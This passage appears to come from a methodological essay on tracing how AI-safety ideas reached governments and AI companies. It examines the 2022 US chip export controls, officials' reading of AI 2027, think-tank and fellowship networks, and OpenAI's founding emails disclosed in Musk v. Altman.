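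Buchanan also said that many of his hypotheses from 2021 had come true, a claim that could reflect hindsight bias. But in the summer of 2020 he had published an article in *Foreign Affairs* telling the United States to focus on computing power instead of data, so he remembers that belief accurately. His beliefs about AGI at the time are less clear. A researcher would want to ask who showed him the scaling paper and what else they talked about.

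The decision to trace is the Biden administration's October 2022 restriction of chip exports to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the administration's chip strategy partly to a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Buchanan said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that officials had justified them by citing nuclear weapons and cryptologic modelling. Yet in Klein's (2025) *New York Times* interview with him, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after its time in office.

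These accounts are compatible, because a policy can make sense without AGI and still need people who believe in powerful AI to push it through a reluctant bureaucracy. Buchanan described how a small group with strong convictions about computing power slowly got other departments to agree. It is useful to ask whether the group would have fought as hard in 2022 if its members had expected AI progress to stall.

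Buchanan said Sullivan gave his group "a lot of rope". Sullivan's own views are harder to trace. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), when a reporter asked him on 13 January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he said he could have answered China or Russia but chose AI. That August, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. He said that transformative AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility that governments had to plan for, but that he didn't think it was inevitable even by 2030.

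The host then asked what had most informed Sullivan's thinking, and suggested private talks with company heads, using the technology, or "manifesto type documents". Sullivan replied that he had consulted widely, meeting the leaders of all the leading AI companies, sceptical technologists, investors and academics. This was a good answer for a public official because nobody could accuse him of listening to only one side, but he didn't say who had persuaded him. Asked about demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, Sullivan said that demos early in his time in office had made an impression. That answer is more specific and could be checked against his calendar.

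Later the host brought up *AI 2027*, and Sullivan said, "I not only read the piece, I shared it extremely broadly". He had also called people to ask how right it was. This is excellent evidence that the scenario reached him, but it came out in April 2025, three months after he left office, so it can't explain anything he did in the White House. Briefing papers from his years there would be more useful, since they might show what officials assumed about AGI at the time and who had advised them.

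Sullivan's wish to stay ahead of China can be explained without AGI. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) quotes a 2019 article in which he and Kurt Campbell declared that the era of engagement with China was over.

The same caution applies to the best-known report on the administration's motives, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It said that Biden's senior officials always came back to China in private, and summed up their attitude as "Nothing else matters, they basically said." That sentence paraphrases an unknown number of unnamed people answering unknown questions. Transformer repeated it without the word "basically" in a passage about a race to AGI, but Axios had written of China beating America to "the AI punch", which could mean AGI or better drones.

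Axios also reports one of the few cases of an official crediting someone for an argument. Sullivan said that the investor Marc Andreessen had told him to think about the benefits of AI applications around the world running on American "rails", and called this "a very fair point". By August he was saying on the podcast that he wanted the world to run on American AI and American chips. He may have thought so before he met Andreessen, but a researcher can compare Andreessen's argument with Sullivan's later statement. Andreessen remembered his discussions with the administration as "absolutely horrifying". He and Sullivan may have been describing different meetings, so it would help to ask both for dates.

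### JD Vance and "AI 2027"

Vice President Vance mentioned his reading without being asked. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), published on 21 May, he was discussing what worried him about AI when he said "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", a passage reproduced in thezvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #117*). He didn't give a name or a title. Six days earlier, the same show had released *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, so Vance almost certainly meant that paper.

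Vance's other answers don't closely match what he had read. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research and then most other work within a few years. Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change", no mass unemployment, and truck drivers who got more sleep. His main worries were teenagers attached to chatbots, the end of cybersecurity, and trouble with satellites.

When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some readers took this as proof that the scenario AI 2027 had failed to persuade him. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would consider a pause at all. To decide between these readings, a researcher needs to know what Vance would have said before he read AI 2027. He had told a summit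 in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, but that was a prepared speech, and he might have been just as open to a pause in private.

Later references to Vance's reading add no evidence. Rodriguez's introduction to Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, listed Vance among more than a million readers of *AI 2027*. If that claim comes from the Douthat interview, it is not independent evidence.

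### Rishi Sunak's government

The dates are clearer for Britain. On 24 May 2023, Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In a speech that October, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of superintelligence. The following week, his government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

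Sunak had therefore encountered the idea by May and adopted it in public by October, and it plausibly led to the summit. But the company heads, the statement and his own advisers all reached him within a few months, and we can't tell from a speech which of them influenced him. Like von der Leyen, he credited experts in general. An interview today would be harder to interpret because he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. He might now give the companies too much credit, or deliberately give them too little.

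### Officials who reject the premise

Everyone discussed so far took powerful AI at least somewhat seriously, and interviews with such people can't show that AI safety writing persuaded them. Suppose 16 of 20 officials who expect AGI soon had read some of it. If 15 of 20 sceptics had read it too, the two groups would barely differ. If only four of the sceptics had, reading and belief would be correlated, though the believers may have sought out the writing because they already agreed with it. Believers may also remember their reading better, so it is safer to establish who read what from emails and calendars.

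Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI in the Trump White House, belongs in the second group. Transformer quotes him calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He had therefore been exposed to the idea but hadn't adopted it. It may still have affected his decisions. Transformer points out that if the AI race isn't a race to AGI, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell American technology everywhere. A researcher should ask Krishnan whether he favoured that policy before he heard the argument for AGI, or came to favour it partly in reaction.

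*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate, people who expect humanity to lose control of it, and people who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the world order. These groups are more informative than a division into believers and sceptics, and interviewing some officials from each would show whether their views had different sources. Some officials will not fit a single group. Vance, for example, expects slow change, which fits the third view, but fears Chinese AI, which fits the first.

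Officials also change their minds because of events. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration, after a year of mocking safety fears, began discussing government review of new models before release. It attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. An official who changed their mind in 2026 may well name Mythos as the reason and be right. Safety writing could still have prepared some people to see what the model meant. To find out, researchers would need to compare officials who had read such writing before being briefed on Mythos with officials who received the same briefing but hadn't.

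### A model interview

Before the interview, the researcher writes out the steps by which an idea could have reached the decision, which Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025), in *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, treat as the basis for the questions. The researcher also does this for the rival explanations, and sends the official a list of relevant dates but no names of thinkers. These questions would suit someone who worked on the October 2022 chip controls:

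1. When did you first work on this? Do you have a calendar, email or note from that time?
2. How did the controls come about, starting before the first meeting you attended?
3. What did you expect AI to be able to do within five or ten years? Did you write that down anywhere?
4. Had you expected something different a year or two earlier? If so, what happened in between?
5. Where did you first come across that view, and who else around you held it?
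6. Who disagreed, and what was their best argument?
7. Which other options did you consider? What would you have recommended if you had been sure that AI progress was about to stall?
8. How much did China's military, the chip industry and the wish to look tough on China matter?
9. Which of the items on this list had you read or heard about by October 2022?
10. Who would remember this differently, and may I talk to them?

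The interviewer names no source before the list in question 9. The list should mix AI safety writing with military studies, company papers and newspaper articles, and include *AI 2027* as a check on officials' memory. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, so if an official remembers reading it in 2022, the researcher should put less trust in the other titles they ticked.

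## How ideas reach government through think tanks, briefings and staff

Officials often can't say who persuaded them of something, but there are usually records of where they worked, who paid for the work and whom they met. Researchers can turn these records into a network in which people and organisations are the nodes, and jobs, grants, briefings and jointly written papers are the links. Each link needs a date to show whether an idea could have passed through it. If someone left a think tank in 2018 and the think tank started working on AGI in 2020, the old job is no evidence that they heard about AGI there.

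A path from an AI safety organisation to an official shows only that the official had an opportunity to encounter the organisation's ideas, and a long path is poor evidence even of that. If an idea has a 30% chance of crossing any one link, its chance of crossing three in a row is under 3%. With ten separate three-link paths, the chance that at least one carries the idea is about 24%. However, many of the paths on a map may depend on one person. If all ten begin with the same link, the chance falls to about 18%, because the idea may never cross that link.

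A short path to an AI safety organisation can also mislead. People in Washington who work on technology and national security go to the same events and move between the same employers, so most of them probably have one, including those who think AGI is nonsense. A researcher should check whether the officials who opposed a policy had paths as short as those who supported it. Even a direct link doesn't prove that someone adopted the organisation's ideas, since plenty of people disagree with their employers, and it doesn't show whether those ideas changed any decision.

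### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how expert networks influence governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members of a profession may share the standards and the project but not the values or causal beliefs.

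Haas expected leaders to turn to such experts when they are uncertain, particularly after a shock. The experts have most influence if leaders hold no strong views, and their influence lasts longer if some of them take jobs inside government. Leaders who already know what they want may consult experts only to justify it, and the experts may then do little more than work out the details.

Nuclear arms control is a precedent for expert influence on AI policy. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an epistemic community of American experts played a key role in creating it. No nuclear war between great powers had happened, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. Nobody has experience of AGI either, so officials planning for it must also rely on somebody's theory.

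Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. A single case is weak evidence of influence, because it is hard to tell whether the experts changed a government's mind or just happened to agree with it. Haas had recommended comparing governments that a community advised with those it didn't, and comparing policy before and after the community became active.

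The AI safety community fits the definition of an epistemic community only loosely. Its members share a fear of catastrophe, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly and whether to race, pause or keep quiet. For technical fields, Haas suggested identifying members by whether the key variables in their models agree. By that test, the people behind the American chip controls look more like an epistemic community than the AI safety community does. They believed that computing power largely determines how capable AI becomes, and they wanted to limit China's supply of it.

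### From Oxford and Georgetown to the White House

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips and to maintain supercomputers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

*WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to a few people whose careers had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, according to Transformer's summary of the report. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed.

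A study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, supports much of this account. Matheny, a former director of CSET, oversaw technology policy for both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the NSC's technology directorate. He and Chris McGuire, a former research director of a national commission on AI, worked with the NSC's economists to find the points in the chip supply chain where the United States could cut China off.

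| Date | Link or decision |
|---|---|
| Before 2021 | Matheny works at FHI and later directs CSET; Chhabra and Buchanan work at CSET |
| Early 2021 | CSET alumni begin joining the White House |
| Summer 2021 | Senior officials approve the NSC's internal technology strategy |
| Late 2021 | A first plan for the chip controls is ready |
| Summer 2022 | Matheny leaves to run RAND, a large think tank |
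| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan |
| 7 October 2022 | The administration announces the controls |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The dates are consistent with this path, since the people with links to CSET were in place before senior officials approved the strategy, and Matheny left after the plan existed. But the path's link to Oxford depends on Matheny alone, because Transformer's summary links neither Chhabra nor Buchanan to FHI. Matheny had also run IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, and could have become worried about Chinese computing there, without FHI's influence.

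The evidence for a path from CSET into government is much stronger. Carnegie found that many of Biden's top technology advisers had developed their thinking at institutes like CSET, and that these institutes had been working on proposals for chip controls since the first Trump administration. That comes close to evidence of adoption, because the people who made the proposals later held jobs where they could carry them out.

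### Whether rivalry with China is enough

Many people in Washington wanted to restrict China's access to technology for reasons that had nothing to do with AGI. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the controls and that Republicans wanted more. The Pentagon feared China's armed forces were catching up. Even CSET's early proposals aimed to keep chips and chip-making equipment from the Chinese military. According to Carnegie, President Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

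The departments also took roughly the positions one would expect without knowing anything about CSET. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and that it was better to keep it dependent on American technology. The CSET alumni worked in the White House, where security officials would probably have argued for controls even without them.

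These departments all agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go, and the beliefs of the NSC's technology team probably mattered more on that second question. An older policy had tried to keep China about two generations of chips behind. The administration decided instead to make the American lead as large as possible, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* records Jake Sullivan announcing that aim in September 2022. The reasoning, according to Carnegie, was that China could soon combine enough older chips to match the computing power of advanced ones for training AI, so a fixed gap would no longer offer protection. The team also believed that AI capability would grow exponentially with computing power, and that small early restrictions would therefore have large effects later.

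Rivalry with China is enough to explain why there were chip controls in 2022, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they were so broad and aimed at the computing power behind AI. A general who worried only about missiles would have had less reason to want controls like these. This fits what Haas expected of experts who advise leaders with settled goals. The leaders had already decided to compete with China, and the experts told them which technology to compete over.

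Officials could have believed in computing power without believing in AGI, though. Former officials described the restrictions to Carnegie as essential to winning a race to AGI, but they said so after ChatGPT had made AGI a common subject. Carnegie warns of possible "self-aggrandizements" by interviewees, and hindsight can distort any official's testimony. The NSC's technology strategy from the summer of 2021 would be much better evidence. If it discusses AGI, the idea was part of the case for controls from the beginning, but officials may have added it later if the strategy discusses only supercomputers and weapons.

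The announcement came when it did partly because of China's reaction to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, a factor unrelated to either account. Lawfare published an article on why the administration had acted at that moment, and one official told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The plan had already been waiting for months while departments argued and chipmakers lobbied against it. The reaction affected the timing of the controls but hardly their content, though a researcher who saw only the public dates might take them for a response to Taiwan.

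### Grants and fellowships

Critics of these networks have focused mostly on funding. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort of its Technology Policy Fellowship. The foundation funded individual fellows and some of their host organisations. Its grant page lists fellows beside their hosts, which include CSIS and the Center for Health Security, so researchers can trace these connections directly.

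The chip controls can't have originated with the fellowship, because the first plan for them was ready before the foundation made this grant. A placement also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and similar technologies, so many of them probably held their views already. They could still pass those views on. According to the programme page, experienced fellows at think tanks might brief policymakers and publish reports. To learn whether any office acted differently as a result, a researcher would have to compare it with similar offices that had no fellow.

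The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, later ran the fellowship itself. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11,837,990 in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, established. It also lists about $17.4 million between 2022 and 2024 from three organisations that manage charitable accounts for other people: National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. The filings do not name the donors whose money these three organisations passed on, so the original source of more than half of the roughly $30 million listed is not visible.

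Summarising an October 2023 Politico story in a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" gaining influence by funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. "Covertly" is a strong word, because the foundation lists the fellows and their hosts on its website, although few people who deal with a congressional office would think to look there. A week later, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in the city in recent months, most with links to effective altruism.

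The Politico story drew two objections to the arrangement. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy favoured a licensing system that would entrench the few large companies able to comply with it. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He considered this improper whether or not the fellows were right about AI.

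Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation and Horizon were separate, and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in a right-wing magazine, reports his explanation that Horizon's people ran the fellowship as "consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own organisation. On his account, the map should link the early fellows directly to the foundation and later ones to it through Horizon. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) presents Horizon as a source of technical expertise for lawmakers struggling to keep up.

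The programme has continued to grow its network. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists past placements at the departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It also reports that over 90% of alumni moved on to full-time work in policy and government. The figure comes from a recruitment notice, but it describes the kind of lasting presence inside institutions that Haas thought made experts' influence endure.

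RAND has also received Open Philanthropy money. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny, the head of RAND, told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. His claim that RAND affected policy is more valuable evidence than any number of links, but he was telling an audience that his own organization's work mattered. It also concerns the 2023 tightening of the controls, so it can't settle where the 2022 version came from. A researcher could test the claim by comparing RAND's analyses with drafts of the new rules from before and after officials received those analyses.

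Matheny also once sat on Horizon's advisory board. He accounts for several of the links that make FHI, CSET, the White House, RAND and Horizon look like one tightly connected group.

### The interests of the sources

Many of the organisations that describe this network also belong to it. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote Transformer's article on the AI race was in residence. Transformer discloses these ties. The article blames technology companies for much of the race with China, which might suit a foundation that worries about those companies. But it also names the foundation's own grantees among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, which a funded outlet has little reason to invent.

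The Carnegie Endowment has hosted Horizon fellows, and CSIS hosted a fellow from Open Philanthropy's 2022 cohort. A researcher should record these links on the map, or the two think tanks will seem more independent than they are. The links don't discredit what either published about the chip controls.

The Washington Examiner, which is hostile to the network, reports in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, an online magazine. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The Examiner then lists the magazine's critical articles about AI. As with a policy that follows a job, the sequence doesn't establish that the grant led to the articles, because the magazine's writers may have already disliked AI companies.

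Friendly and hostile outlets largely agree about who worked where and who paid. Those facts are probably right, though the outlets may have copied one another. The outlets disagree about what these ties accomplished, and their interests are much more likely to affect what they report on that question.

### Ideas that started with the companies

Some ideas reached government by routes other than the one usually shown in maps of this network, which runs from safety researchers through think tanks. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

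If the report is correct, Altman combined AGI, China and the Manhattan Project in a government briefing seven years before the US-China commission did. This weakens the best evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay inspired the commission, which is that the essay had recently made that combination famous. In the earlier comparison, commissioners who got the idea from other contacts had a 30% chance of linking AGI to the Manhattan Project. If company executives had been making that link since 2017, 45% may be fairer. The probability that the essay was the source then falls from 25% to 19%, and the probability that other contacts were the source rises from 64% to 72%. The change is modest because Altman's briefing was private and there is no evidence that any commissioner heard of it.

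The AI safety community may bear some responsibility for Altman's pitch. OpenAI's founders knew its arguments, and Altman may have taken part of the idea from them. But warning that AGI would be dangerous is different from claiming that China had a secret programme to build it. If Altman added that claim, he changed the idea in the way most likely to produce a race.

Ideas can also move from think tanks to companies. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining them, and use their military superiority to deter those that refused. Amodei has also called for tighter export controls.

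The links between Amodei and the government are circular. Amodei helped write the 2020 scaling paper that impressed Buchanan, who then worked on the chip controls in a White House where Matheny was also an adviser. Matheny went on to run RAND, Amodei took his strategy from a RAND draft, and officials could read about it in his essay. Treating any one of these men as the source would be a mistake, but dated drafts would help show what each added. If RAND's draft already contained the chip restrictions, Amodei mainly brought them to a larger audience.

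Co-authorship spreads ideas between groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) was written by the head of the Center for AI Safety, an investor who was formerly chief executive of Google, and the chief executive of Scale AI, a military contractor. It proposed a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear strategy. Eric Schmidt had also chaired the national commission where McGuire worked, and he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. An official who adopted the proposal could have heard it from the safety researcher, the investor or the contractor, or from someone who knew all three.

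### Think tanks after 2023

RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. Mitre and Predd explain in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND treats AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as technically credible, because assuming otherwise could leave the country unprepared. RAND has adopted the idea in a limited sense, accepting AGI as something to plan for without committing to a date.

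RAND's publications reach different conclusions. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects a sprint to AGI and recommends a long effort to spread the use of AI through the economy. RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts supported its author. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could produce a dangerous race. They want their country to become resilient enough not to panic if a rival gets ahead. A researcher can therefore infer very little from an official's link to RAND about which view of AGI that official heard.

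RAND also brings in people from elsewhere. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes contributions from Miles Brundage, formerly of FHI and OpenAI, and James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on why states go to war. The publication is dated evidence of a link between its contributors, but it can't show who influenced whom.

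Exercises may leave a deeper impression than reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes "Day After AGI" games in which participants face a national crisis caused by advanced AI and advise a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 later games about severe economic disruption. If serving officials took part, the attendance lists would be excellent records of who was exposed to these ideas. Asking participants for their AGI timelines before and after a game would test whether they adopted them.

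By September 2026 RAND had published a strategy for reaching superintelligence safely and with an American advantage. *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises the strategy (Clark, 2026). RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending now to keep several options open. These include American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt, and self-sustaining settlements that might survive if everything else failed.

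RAND lists decisive strategic advantage as one of five main uncertainties. If the United States could gain and keep such a lead, acting alone might make sense, but if AI spreads too quickly, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the world. A strategy for the US government thus includes Bostrom's term as a question to investigate, which is a more careful use of the idea than the US-China commission made in 2024. The other uncertainties include how soon AI becomes dangerous and whether people can live with it at all, so the strategy includes the safety community's fears as well as its argument about power.

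In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn the dispute over AGI into work on concrete strategies. In August 2026 another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if AI keeps improving with scale, and that many AI company leaders believe this improvement will continue. An official who first read about the idea there would probably remember it as an industry forecast, even if the executives had got it from Bostrom.

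## What letters and testimony show about the founding of AI companies

Jobs and grants show who could have influenced whom, but rarely what anyone was thinking. For OpenAI, researchers can read what the founders wrote to one another as they made decisions. Elon Musk founded the company in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and later sued, claiming it had betrayed its non-profit mission. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made years of private messages public. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic have left much less to read.

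### Records made at the time

An email from 2015 is better evidence of its author's motives that year than the same person's testimony in 2026. The author wrote it before anyone knew that OpenAI would succeed or that people would argue about who was to blame for it. Hindsight can distort even an honest witness's memory of that time. The emails were also private and dated, and the people who wrote them were trying to start a company rather than leave a record. Court disclosure is an unusually good source of such documents because each side has to hand over the relevant ones, including those that are embarrassing.

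The trial gave several chances to check memories against records. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about emails he wrote before OpenAI was founded, which discussed whether a for-profit structure would be better. One of them, from 20 November 2015, appears in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In it, Musk thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). But The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists another email from the same month in which he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", which is a charity. Either side could give the wrong impression by accurately quoting only one of these emails.

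Altman remembered events more accurately. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he testified that Musk left in 2018 because he had lost faith in OpenAI, and had said in an email that it would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind. Musk wrote that email in December 2018, ten months after he left the board. But three weeks before leaving, he had written that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", so Altman's account is at least plausible. Musk had also failed to get control of the company in autumn 2017, which may have mattered just as much.

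The parties choose which documents to file, and OpenAI also chose which to publish. In March 2024 OpenAI released several emails in the post announcing that it would move to dismiss Musk's claims. That December it released more, to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. In one message, OpenAI blacked out the word most important for tracing the fear of a rival's AGI. The trial exhibit shows that Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

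Some things never got into writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. The founders' decision to start the company and the investors' decision to fund it need separate explanations.

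Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, ran these conferences on advanced AI with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the danger of superintelligence, co-founded the institute. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits him with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

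The summit can't have given Legg the ambition to build AGI. He had suggested the term to Goertzel around 2002, and in 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". Safety writers may have influenced him earlier, since people interested in AGI were then a small group who read one another's work online. But he and Hassabis would probably have tried to start a company like DeepMind even if they had never gone to San Francisco.

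It is harder to judge how much an introduction from Yudkowsky would have affected DeepMind's funding. Shortform (2026) summarises an interview in which Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, says that Thiel's partner Luke Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, and that Thiel contributed by letting partners back improbable ideas. If he is right, Thiel's own views on AGI mattered less than the usual story suggests. But DeepMind's founders still had to reach somebody at the firm, and few other investors in 2010 would have listened to a pitch about AGI. An introduction from Yudkowsky could have decided whether they got the money, or only how soon. The public evidence is mostly recollection, in this case a summary of a biographer's account of other people's memories, so the firm's internal notes on the deal would help a lot.

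### OpenAI

Altman and Musk had both encountered the safety community's ideas before they planned OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) dates the two-part post to February 2015. In the second part, Altman mentioned the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, for reading drafts. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode, describes a 2015 meeting that Musk, Sutskever and Hassabis attended with Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

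On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed to "create the first general AI" and spread its power among individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Brockman, in an early blog post, recalled OpenAI as "just an idea" at a dinner that August, but by then Altman had sent Musk a mission and a list of possible board members.

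Altman's email is the best evidence for the charge that warnings about AGI led people to build it. He took the danger seriously and concluded that he should start a laboratory. That conclusion also depended on believing that nobody could prevent AGI and that Google would be a worse owner than a new non-profit, neither of which follows from the danger.

The founders' main fear was that one company or person would control AGI. In November 2015 Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and objected that his terms could make him the dictator. Their fear is essentially Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but nobody in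 these messages uses that phrase, and Musk borrowed his wording from Tolkien. A search for Bostrom's vocabulary would therefore have missed these messages.

How strongly a message shows what its writer believed depends on whom the writer wanted to impress. Musk was known to worry about AI, so Altman had reason to emphasise DeepMind even if he mostly wanted a famous backer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he would write the May email if he feared DeepMind, and 40% if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, texted him that she saw a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Suppose the chance of her writing that was 30% if she was afraid and 2% if she wasn't. The ratio is then 15, so the text is strong evidence of her own fear in 2018, but it is little evidence of Altman's in 2015. The best evidence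 about Musk at the founding is his November 2015 explanation for giving the project his time. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

A dispute about openness shows how easily a researcher could overestimate the influence of a safety argument. OpenAI launched in December 2015 promising to share its research widely. Six days later, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised the plan on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the safety community. It objected to Musk and Altman discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. Hassabis sent Musk the post in January. Within about an hour, Sutskever replied to Musk that if AI improved very suddenly, openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He added that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI got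 closer, and Musk answered "Yup".

The blog post that appears to have changed OpenAI's policy in one morning may only have prompted Sutskever to state the reasoning, because the founders had already thought about secrecy. Altman had written in June 2015 about deciding which work to release, and in November he planned to require the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. Hassabis's wording also needs checking against the exhibit, since *OpenAI Email Archives* has him denying that openness would solve "the safety problem", whereas The Verge has "the AI problem".

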